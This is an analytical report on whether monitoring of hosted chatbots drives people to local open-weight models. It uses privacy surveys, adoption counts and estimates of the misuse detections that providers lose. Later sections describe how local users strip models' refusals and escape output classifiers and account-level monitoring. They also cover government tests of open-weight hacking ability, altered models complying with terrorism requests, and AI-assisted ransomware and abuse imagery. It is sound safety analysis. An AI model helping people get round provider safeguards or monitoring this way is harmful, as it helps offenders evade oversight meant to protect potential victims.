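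Fear of surveillance only partly explains the British case. Some people did not want to hand over their identity documents, while others were too young or wanted to avoid the inconvenience. All of them faced a barrier to something they wanted, and a VPN removed it within minutes.

Preibusch's search data suggest that changes to familiar products also attract more attention than distant surveillance does. He used Microsoft's records, including Bing searches. In the week after the PRISM news, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. It rose by 0.03 and 0.05 points in two later weeks, when the press reported that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. Because news coverage of surveillance continued throughout, the timing suggests, but does not prove, that the product changes caused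 the larger increases. For comparison, the birth of Prince George that July raised the share of users searching for him by 1.5 points in a day.

If the same holds for chatbots, a demand for identity documents or a sudden wave of bans should send more people to local models than another story about a police referral. Researchers could test this by counting active users of local-model programs before and after each kind of event. They would need to count again several months later, because first-week counts would have greatly overstated the lasting effect in the British case.

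### Carrying on as before

Most Americans changed little after the Snowden revelations of 2013. In WFDD's *Most Americans' Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations, Study Finds*, Mary Madden of the Pew Research Center said that 87% of adults had heard of the government's monitoring programmes. A third of them, or 29% of all adults, had taken at least one step to hide or shield their information. Most of the steps were small. Of the people who had heard of the programmes, 17% had changed their privacy settings on social media and 15% had avoided certain apps. A quarter were using more complex passwords, according to the Pew Research Center, but these do not stop a company from handing over data.

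The gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behavior is called the privacy paradox. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by Athey, Catalini and Tucker, is a well-known demonstration based on an experiment with 3,108 MIT undergraduates who had signed up for a gift of $100 in Bitcoin. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a pizza to share in return. Students offered pizza were much more likely to give genuine addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

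The students also had to choose a digital wallet for the money. Some wallets worked like a bank, with a company that could see every transaction, while another let users keep control on their own computers. This resembles the choice between a hosted and a local model. Many students took whichever wallet was at the top of the list, even if it fit their stated preferences badly. Students who read a reassuring but irrelevant message about encryption became less likely to protect themselves from surveillance in other ways.

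These results show how easily a small reward or a little extra effort outweighs a general concern. They are weaker evidence that the concern is insincere, because a friend's university email address is not very private, and students who were receiving free money had little reason to study the options.

Solove argues more broadly in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people who give up some information are judging a particular risk in a particular setting, and may still value privacy in general. Nobody can investigate every company that holds their data, so people may do nothing because the task is so large. The Pew survey partly supports him, since 54% thought it would be somewhat or very difficult to find tools and strategies for more privacy.

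A shopping-mall experiment gives another reason not to infer too much from inaction. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and others a $12 card that would link purchases to their names, then let them swap one for the other. About 52% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. Shoppers received their cards at random, so the two groups should have cared about privacy equally and differed only in which card they started with.

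People may also stay with a familiar service because they misunderstand the alternative. Abu-Salma, Sasse and colleagues interviewed 60 people for *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017). The largest obstacle was that their contacts were scattered across different apps. Many also did not understand end-to-end encryption, and some believed ordinary text messages were at least as secure. Others saw no point in changing because they thought a capable attacker would get through anyway. Better design would not have helped these people much, because they doubted that the tool would protect them.

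### Protection without a decision

In April 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for everyone using an up-to-date version of the app, about a billion people. It used a method that the makers of Signal had developed. Users kept the same app and contacts and didn't have to understand the method. Many probably noticed only a short message saying that their chats were now encrypted. Signal had offered much the same protection for years, but people had to install another app to get it, and it had reached a tiny fraction of that number.

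The comparison is not a clean experiment, because WhatsApp already had an enormous number of users. Together with the gift cards, though, it is strong evidence that making privacy the default can spread it much faster than fear does. A default also lets a company make communications unreadable on a vast scale even if no user is trying to escape surveillance, which is one reason governments have fought so hard over encryption.

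The same could happen with AI. If a phone maker shipped a local model as the default assistant, many people would stop sending their questions to a server, whether or not they had ever worried about who read them.

### How far the comparison holds for local models

A person who wants a local model today usually has to choose it, as with Tor or Signal. They have to install a program and find several gigabytes of disk space, and the answers may be slower or worse. Tor similarly slows browsing by relaying traffic through several computers. The MIT students responded to much smaller inconveniences. Evidence from earlier tools suggests that most people who say they fear chatbot monitoring will not move to a local model while it remains this much trouble.

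The messaging evidence is too pessimistic a guide to local models in one important respect. Network effects did much to keep people on WhatsApp, but a local model works just as well if nobody else the user knows has one. Signal's difficulties are therefore weak evidence of how many people would try a local model if it became easy to use and nearly as good as hosted models.

DuckDuckGo and VPNs are closer comparisons because a person can adopt either one alone. Both kept some of their gains, but DuckDuckGo remained tiny compared with Google, even though both tools were much easier to adopt than a local model is now. If effort is the main obstacle, local use should grow as installation gets simpler and small models improve, even without a privacy scandal, whereas growth driven mainly by fear should follow scandals and then fade.

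Local models also let people divide their use by subject. Someone can keep a hosted chatbot for work and holiday plans, and use a local model only for questions about drugs or a court case. They would still be an active customer of the hosted service, so a survey of people who had given up their chatbot would miss them. Yet the provider would no longer see the prompts they least wanted it to read. A person planning a crime could do the same, and would have to put up with the weaker local model only for the incriminating questions.

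## How far privacy moves chatbot users to local models

Surveys give a first indication of whether people divide their questions this way and how many worry enough about privacy to change tools. They measure worry better than they measure what people do about it.

### Worry about hosted chatbots

Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *“AI is from the devil.” Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing*, surveyed 422 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer researchers' questions. 138 respondents used only hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT, 122 used hosted chatbots and said they also ran a model locally, 41 said they used only a local model, and 121 used no chatbot. Most respondents lived in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or in South Africa.

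In the survey, three-quarters of non-users said they would be at least moderately worried if a chatbot service had access to their physical health data, compared with just under half of users. But when asked why they did not use chatbots, 65% of non-users wrote that they had no need or no opportunity, and only 10% mentioned a lack of trust.

Near the end, the survey asked users what would make them stop using hosted services. A privacy reason, such as a leak or the sale of their conversations, came up in 53% of the answers, far ahead of unreliable information (17%) and higher prices (15%). That figure may overstate how many people are ready to leave, because the question followed many others about privacy, which probably put the subject in their minds. People who stop using ChatGPT also do not necessarily install a local model. Many respondents said they would quit if the service stored their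 personal data, yet they were still using hosted services, which commonly store it.

People who used both local and hosted models could have kept their sensitive questions to local models, but on average they seem to have shared more with hosted services than people who used only those services. About 80% of them had shared something about their mental health with a hosted service, compared with 46% of hosted-only users. For criminal records, the shares were 23% and 5%. The survey instructions were to leave local use out of these answers.

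They also used hosted chatbots more often. More than 70% did so at least once a day, compared with about 42% of the hosted-only group, so they had more occasions to share information of any kind. Some may still have held back their worst secrets, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that local models generally keep sensitive questions from reaching providers.

Many users may know too little about monitoring to fear it. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults. Only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The survey listed six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, and 43% of respondents were unaware of all six. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent,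 doctor or other trusted person. The figure was 43% among parents.

DuckDuckGo found that 58% of people are uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations. This finding deserves some caution because DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and promotes its own private AI chat service, so it benefits if people distrust other chatbots. The finding also concerns training, which is a different worry from being reported to the police.

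With that caution, the survey allows a rough guess at the first two terms of *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*, the share of users whom monitoring displaces. Take 25% for *a*, the share who know about the monitoring, and 58% for *b*, the share of those who fear it. Then

*a* × *b* = 0.25 × 0.58 ≈ 15%

so about one user in seven both knows and is afraid. Keeping the earlier invented values for the other two terms (20% of the fearful change tools, and 10% of those choose a local model), the result is 0.3% of users. Both survey figures are stand-ins for what the formula needs, and *a* could rise quickly. DuckDuckGo ran its survey before the Florida arrest over messages to Claude, for example.

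Software developers should be among the first to switch to local models, because they are more likely to know that these models exist and to be able to install them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in a large annual poll of programmers, 81% of respondents had concerns about security and data privacy when using AI agents, and 81.4% had used OpenAI's GPT models for development work in the past year. If both figures described the same group, at least 62% of them would be worried and using OpenAI's models anyway. Agreeing with a statement about "concerns" is easy, and such concerns had not driven most developers away from the largest provider.

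### Reasons for running a model locally

Zufferey and colleagues also asked the 163 people who reported using a local model why they at least sometimes preferred it to a hosted service. People could tick several reasons.

| Reason | Also use hosted services (122 people) | Use only a local model (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 59% | 54% |
| Privacy | 50% | 54% |
| Performance | 36% | 44% |
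| Price | 33% | 24% |

Availability includes being able to work without a good internet connection. Across the 21 countries with the most respondents, people reported local use more often where connections were slower. Privacy came a close second, but selecting it is weak evidence that privacy led someone to use a local model. Someone who installed a model to use on a train could select privacy too, and Zufferey and colleagues suspect that an open question would have drawn fewer privacy answers. Local users were also no more worried than hosted-only users about any type of data in the survey.

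Some of them may not have been running a local model. In the screening survey of 1,993 people, about 37% reported some local use, which is implausibly high for something that takes a suitable computer and a download of several gigabytes. Three-quarters of the South African respondents reported local use, but without them the figure would still be about 27%. Some people may have thought that an app on their phone counted as local. The researchers did not ask which program or model people used, so they could not remove such answers.

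For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and modify models on their own machines. The material dates from March 2023 to January 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts into 56 topics and picked 23 that suited their questions. They then analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the most-discussed threads in those topics. Only 55 of the 134 posts came from the topics about what openness means and why people adopt open models. One researcher labelled all the passages by theme and discussed the labelling regularly with the rest of the team.

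Privacy was one motive among several. One member did not want "some American company that's getting rich off my data" to see their code or private details. Another used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' confidentiality.

Members also wanted a model that would stay the same. Unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken one person's work, which cannot happen with a model stored on one's own disk. People still complain about this. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One*, a 2026 blog post by someone who runs an AI server at home, recounts how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began treating some users' "high" setting as "low" in August 2026. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company was running an experiment, which it had not included in its published list of changes.

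Others liked being able to experiment without paying for each attempt. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity and would have cost $400 through the cheapest hosted service.

Many members resented refusals. One compared a model with safety filters to "a dull knife that can't cut", and members used altered models, which refuse less, for horror stories and erotic role play. Frustration with refusals may matter more for misuse detection than privacy does. A refusal stops people at the moment they want something, so it can prompt them to switch to a local model the same day, even if they have never heard of provider monitoring. British age checks also stopped people at that moment, and VPN sign-ups jumped within hours.

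Several things put members off local models. Installing one could mean searching through scattered code repositories, a process one member called "a usability nightmare". Local models were generally less capable, particularly across languages, and hosted models were cheaper for very long inputs. One member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years before it worked out cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

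The study by Lee and colleagues was designed to describe these motives and cannot rank them. They chose threads by number of comments, so subjects that people enjoy arguing about would appear more often than ones they all take for granted. The forum's members were already interested in local models, so the sample mostly excludes people who considered one but stayed with ChatGPT, as well as those who installed one but never posted. The posts also end in January 2025, before the public knew much about police referrals by AI companies. A useful ranking would come from asking a random sample of chatbot users to name the one reason without which they would not have switched.

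Cost may have become a stronger motive since then. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, a 2026 post on the Mozilla.ai blog, says that discussion of local AI used to be mostly about privacy, and attributes the renewed interest to the rising cost of cloud AI. The home-server author, however, reports that the price of mid-range hosted models fell 36% over twelve months. Both could be right, because software agents use so many tokens that a company's bill can rise while the price of each token falls.

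For one person, though, saving money is a poor reason to buy the hardware. The home server, which has two graphics cards, cost $6,000 to $8,000. By its owner's estimate, it saves about $20 a month compared with a subscription, so it would take 25 to 33 years to pay for itself. The owner keeps it for control, which includes privacy, and still sends complex tasks to a larger model in the cloud. For a company, by the same author's figures, an eight-processor server that replaces heavy pay-per-token use by agents can pay for itself in less than three months. Savings are therefore quite likely to drive growth in local use at companies, even when they don't drive it among hobbyists.

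### Confidentiality rules at institutions

Hospitals, banks and universities often want local models because laws or contracts limit where they can send other people's data. This privacy motive has little to do with fear of being watched.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) explains that medical and social researchers usually reach sensitive data, such as health records, through secure systems with very restricted internet access. Even agreements that let researchers keep data on their own machines often forbid them to send individuals' records to an outside service. A promise from OpenAI to stop reporting users to the police would make no difference to these researchers, because they would still not be allowed to send it the records.

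Nixon and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 20 data-preparation tasks from a long-running British study of young people. The two best models, which need a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory or a Mac with at least 32, completed about 88% of the average task. Among models that suit a mainstream computer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b completed 81% and a smaller one from the Chinese company Alibaba 68%. The smallest model, which can run on almost anything, produced nothing usable. For routine work of this kind, people with a good computer now give up much less by using local models than the forum's members did in 2023.

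Most use of this kind does not replace use of a monitored service. If a researcher was never allowed to put health records into ChatGPT, analysing them with a local model on a university computer takes no prompts away from the provider. The institution can also keep logs and investigate its own staff, whereas nobody does this for a person using a local model alone at home. If a hospital installed a local model for 2,000 employees, private AI use would appear to surge, even if none of them had worried about surveillance.

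Keeping data on the device doesn't reassure everyone, either, and people who don't believe that a local model is private have no privacy reason to install one. Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, built an on-device tool for analysing interview transcripts and tried it with four researchers. They rated its security around the middle of the scale, and most were concerned about what data it collected while they used it. One wondered whether an open model might contain malicious code that takes users' data. Four people are far too few to generalise from, but their doubts resemble those of the people who told Abu-Salma and colleagues that a capable attacker would get past any encryption.

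### How many people run models locally

The best recent count comes from Ollama, one of the programs that left typed prompts on the disk in Murtuza's tests. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* gives the company's figure of 8.9 million developers a month in mid-2026, twice as many as in January, and almost a million installs a week. Ollama published the figure while announcing new investment, so it had a strong incentive to count generously.

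More importantly, not all of Ollama's users run models locally. Ollama began as a program for running models on one's own computer, but it now also rents out time on its own servers, with the same commands, for models too large for a laptop. Someone who sends a prompt to Ollama's cloud has only changed provider. Ollama's press release describes both uses but gives a single total for users. That total also mixes hobbyists with institutions, since SiliconANGLE reports that Ollama has customers in government, healthcare and finance. But it leaves out people who run local models only with LM Studio, llama.cpp or another program.

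As a rough comparison, if hosted chatbots have 500 million users in total, a cautious figure when ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions, Ollama's 8.9 million would be 1.8% of that. Tripling it to allow for other programs would give 5.3%, and some of those people would be using Ollama's cloud rather than local models. The real share of chatbot users who run local models is probably a few per cent at most, far below the 27% or 37% in the Prolific sample. The share who run them because of monitoring must be smaller still.

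Download counts are far larger. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for distributing them. Their cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. A download here means any request for a model's files, including automated requests. A company that downloads a model afresh for each of 50 daily code tests adds 1,500 downloads a month without adding a user, while a hospital whose 2,000 employees share one copy might add only one.

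Lambert and Brand warn that automated requests inflate download counts, particularly for small models, which are the ones that fit on ordinary computers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the tracked downloads, which could reflect use on millions of laptops or a great deal of automatic testing. The counts also miss people who get their models elsewhere, such as from the Chinese site ModelScope. A sixfold rise suggests that open models are spreading quickly, and Lambert and Brand find similar trends in other measures, but the rise cannot be converted into a number of people. OpenRouter's traffic doesn't measure local use either, because all of it runs on companies' servers.

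A lack of suitable hardware limits how far local use can spread for now. According to the home-server author, a second-hand computer that can run a good 27-billion-parameter model costs $1,300 to $1,800. In a class of 100 students taught by a friend of the author, only four had a machine that could run it. The author dismisses the class as an unfair sample because the students were not technical and would never buy such hardware for work. That objection is fair when estimating what professional programmers can afford. But non-technical students are a better guide than a home-server owner to what ordinary chatbot users could do tomorrow, although a single class is limited evidence. Smaller models would run on more of the students' machines but give weaker answers.

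### Separating privacy from everything else

Growth in local use after a privacy scandal can be misleading evidence that the scandal caused it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it may refer users who threaten others to the police. Local use may well have risen around then, and anyone looking for an effect of surveillance could wrongly attribute the rise to the disclosure.

But OpenAI had also released its open-weight models, gpt-oss, earlier the same month. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, called them "really good", and the smaller version ran on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. At about the same time, Ollama released its first app with an ordinary chat window. Until then people had to type commands, which Willison thought was "not much use" to anyone who wasn't used to it. The better free model, the easier way to run it and the new reason to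 worry about privacy all came at about the same time, and any one of them alone could have increased the number of local users.

The growth of Ollama in 2026 has the same problem. Its users doubled between January and July, and during that period news broke that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police. Ollama's chief executive, Jeff Morgan, instead attributes the growth to open models becoming good enough for coding agents around January. He has an interest in saying so, but January was before the Tumbler Ridge story broke.

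A better test compares people who learned about the monitoring with similar people who did not. Both groups could use the new models and the new app, so those should raise local use in both. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. With *Y* as the share of people who actively use a local model,

effect = (*Y* exposed, after − *Y* exposed, before) − (*Y* unexposed, after − *Y* unexposed, before)

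An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

| Group | Before the disclosure | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned of the police referrals | 2.0% | 3.1% | +1.1 points |
| Did not learn of them | 2.0% | 2.8% | +0.8 points |

By this comparison, the disclosure added 0.3 points. A simple before-and-after study would give 1.1 points, because it would include the 0.8 points of growth that would have happened anyway.

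This calculation is only right if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and such groups are hard to find. People who read about police referrals probably also read about new models, so they would have taken up gpt-oss faster whatever OpenAI disclosed. Businesses with zero-retention contracts had less reason to worry about the news, but businesses and individuals respond differently to a free model. Researchers could check for bias by repeating the calculation around an earlier model release with no privacy news, much as Marthews and Tucker did with a made-up date. If the supposedly exposed group also grew faster then, the comparison is biased.

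Random assignment would avoid the problem. Researchers could show half the members of a panel a plain description of how providers monitor chats and report users, and show the other half an equally long notice about something else. With the members' permission, the researchers would then record which AI programs the members used over the next six months. Festic and colleagues similarly randomised reminders of surveillance, but they measured how comfortable people felt, not which tools people went on to use. The panel study should record active use rather than installs, and should cover hosted chatbots as well as local models.

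The study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*²

where *p* is the average share of people who use a local model and *δ* is the difference the study should be able to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% level of significance. For the shares in the example, *p* is 2.95% and *δ* is 0.3 percentage points, so each group needs about 51,000 people. The Prolific survey had 422 in total. An effect of 3 points would need only about 730 people in each group (with *p* at 4.3%), so a study of moderate size could at least rule out a mass departure.

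Neither Zufferey and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues attempted such a comparison. Lee and colleagues say that research is scarce even on why people adopt open models. A large provider could start the experiment most easily because it already controls which notices its users see, but it would need their consent to learn what they run on their own computers. People who object to being monitored are unlikely to consent, so the study would tend to lose the people it most needs to follow.

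## What safety loses when use leaves the provider

Nobody knows how many people switch to local models because of monitoring, but we can work out what is lost for safety when a dangerous person does. Providers monitor use for several purposes, and they can't achieve any of them when that person runs a model locally.

### What a provider can no longer do

A hosted service can check a model's answer before the user sees it. If someone talks the model into explaining how to build a weapon, a separate classifier may still block the explanation. Someone running a model locally only has to get past the model's own refusals, and people who have the weights can often remove those.

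Providers also lose the ability to ban users who move to local models. This loss is smaller than it looks, because banned users can open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

Losing the ability to see patterns across conversations is more serious, and it begins before a person has stopped using the service entirely. Suppose a provider investigates an account only after two flags, and its software flags 90% of incriminating conversations. Someone who has two such conversations on the service has an 81% chance of being investigated (0.9 × 0.9). If they have one of the two with a local model, the chance falls to zero. The provider also has less to tell the police if it does become suspicious.

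A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix it for everyone or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking ability of open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent, because people can keep copying the weights and running them on private systems.

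Providers also stop learning how criminals use their models. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that one person had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into 17 organisations over about three months, steal their data and demand ransoms, some above half a million dollars. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) fairly cites the case as evidence that AI companies mostly react after the damage. But because the criminal used a hosted model, Anthropic could at least publish how the attacks worked. If the criminal had used a local model, the victims might never have learned that AI was involved.

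### A simple estimate of the loss

The direct loss can be written as

detections lost = people who move × share of them who are misusers × chance the provider would have caught each one

Suppose one million people move, 1 in 10,000 of them is a misuser, and the provider would have caught half of those. Then

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 50 detections lost

One million is a plausible scale for the first number. If hosted chatbots have 500 million users and monitoring displaces 0.3% of them, which is a rough guess, that would be 1.5 million people. The other two numbers are invented, because nobody has published a sound estimate of either.

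The calculation assumes that misusers are no more likely to move than other users, which is hard to believe. The next table drops that assumption. It covers 100 million users, including 10,000 misusers, and keeps the catch rate at 50%.

| Ordinary users who move | Misusers who move | Total movers | Misusers among them | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000,900 | 1,000 | 500 |
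| 1% | 50% | 1,004,900 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1% | 9,999,100 | 100 | 50 |

When half the misusers move instead of 1%, the total number of movers rises by less than half a per cent, but the loss of detections is fifty times as large. When ten times as many ordinary people move, the loss stays at 50. The number of privacy-minded people who install a local model is therefore a very poor measure of the harm. A government that tried to reduce that number could inconvenience nine million harmless people without recovering any detections.

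The catch rate will not stay at 50% either. The misusers who move first are probably the careful ones, who would also have used stolen keys or spread their requests over several accounts. If the provider would have caught only 10% of the 5,000 misusers in the third row, it loses 500 detections rather than 2,500. The loss is larger because misusers are more willing to move, but smaller because those who move are more cautious. Without data on both effects, even the order of magnitude of the loss is uncertain.

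A lost detection would not necessarily have prevented a crime, since most detections end in a ban and police referrals are rare. If one detection in five would have stopped some harm, losing 50 detections means ten more harmful acts. Those ten could all be romance scams or could include a school shooting, so the number of lost detections is a poor measure of how much people suffer.

The formula leaves out misusers who start with a local model and never had a hosted account, since monitoring did not drive them away.

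### How ordinary demand helps misusers

People who want privacy for innocent reasons can make local models more useful to criminals without meaning to. Their demand encourages programmers to write simpler installers and developers to train better small models, and anyone can download both. This indirect effect could in principle be larger than the direct effect, because the better tools are available to everyone who would misuse them, including people who had never worried about monitoring.

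The number of detections lost because of privacy demand depends on how much of the improvement in local tools it is responsible for. Suppose better tools raise the share of the 10,000 misusers who run local models from 10% to 20%. At a 50% catch rate, the provider loses 500 detections when the extra 1,000 leave. Privacy demand is responsible for 50 of those if it accounts for a tenth of the improvement, and five if it accounts for a hundredth.

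For the largest open-weight models, the figure may be closer to a hundredth. A person who downloads weights usually pays the developer nothing, and companies that pay to use an open-weight model often pay someone other than the developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek, according to 张's Chinese-language article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. The article also reports that within three weeks of the Chinese company Z.ai releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, 26 competitors were selling access to the model, eight of them at a lower price, and Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%.

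Developers are now trying to charge those competitors. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate commercial agreement. Goldman says other Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms in the same way (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). People who run a model at home would not pay these fees.

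The customers of those platforms mostly want cheap programming help. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

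Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, presents open-weight models as a cheaper alternative that may be undermining the U.S. strategy of leading through the most advanced models. A company or government that wants to weaken that strategy has good reason to keep publishing weights even if no private individual cares about surveillance.

The indirect effect is probably stronger for small models and the programs that run them, because home users are a large part of their audience. It is strongest for altered models that no longer refuse, since criminals can download the same files that hobbyists make and share publicly. But much of the hobbyists' demand comes from irritation with refusals, and that irritation would remain even if providers promised never to report anyone to the police.

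### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Someone who misuses AI and switches to an open-weight model usually has to settle for a less capable one. AISI's July 2026 tests give the most careful estimate of the gap in hacking ability.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a website's defences, at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models released between January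 and September 2025.

AISI considers the network result weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no staff watching for intruders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended bank's network. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its estimate may slightly understate their abilities.

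The models' own safeguards barely hindered the tests, and price was no obstacle. One long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

Later results show how quickly such measurements go out of date. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading closed models. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the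 two best closed models did so in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

By December an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with the closed models of June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot had released the model in October and published the weights in November, so the gap was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the models that anyone can download have become more capable. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it published the weights. If so, a model that is good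 at programming in general may not need much hacking data to be good at hacking.

Others have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in different ways. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares them using an Epoch AI index that combines many hacking tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that result in October. For general ability, Epoch AI has calculated an average gap for 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight score.

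| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

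Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Raschka's figure for the leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It had grown to 93 by 3 December only because no better open-weight model had come out since.

These estimates all describe the best open-weight models, which few criminals could run at home. In 2025, Epoch AI examined models that fit on one top-of-the-range gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500. These models matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. The estimates therefore apply to a gang that can rent or buy a server, but understate the lag for a lone offender with a good gaming computer.

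The gap also matters less once a local model is good enough for the crime. A romance scammer does not need the best model, and probably has not needed a hosted one for some time, while someone trying to break into a hospital's network gains more from each improvement. AISI values the gap mainly because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

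### Documented misuse of open-weight models

Capability tests measure how much a model could help a criminal, but not whether it would. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested this in a pilot published in July 2026. It sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave more help than an ordinary web search would. In 15% of cases, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway.

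Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight. The two safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so openness did not separate the safe models from the unsafe ones. The large difference was between models with their safety training and models without it. Two of the open-weight models were altered copies that other people had made and put online, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

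Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, with no follow-up, so its figures probably understate how much help a persistent person could get. The figures measure how readily models helped in a test and don't show how many terrorists have asked for such help.

Evidence of actual crimes is patchier. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Of these, 177 date from 2026, up to 17 November. The reports name the model in only 119 cases. Providers' records are one of the main ways to confirm that an attacker used AI, so a hosted model is more likely to be identified than a local one. A low count of attacks with local models could therefore mean either that such attacks are rare or that many go unrecognised.

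One early example, PromptLock, was an experiment by researchers at New York University rather than a crime. They built ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its own attack code, and showed that the idea could work. They explained this after the security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found PromptLock.

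The evidence is much stronger for child sexual abuse material. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, reported on a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged almost 3,000 illegal under UK law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed to make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect them.

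In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights are public, to make thousands of sexual images of children. According to the prosecutors, he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, and Instagram, not an AI company, reported him to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases.

### The marginal-risk reply

Defenders of open models reply that critics should assess marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it, and not just list crimes. Before chatbots, terrorists had search engines and fraudsters had scripts. On this view, anyone who blames local models for a crime has to show that the criminal could not have done it nearly as well with a library, a website or a hosted model.

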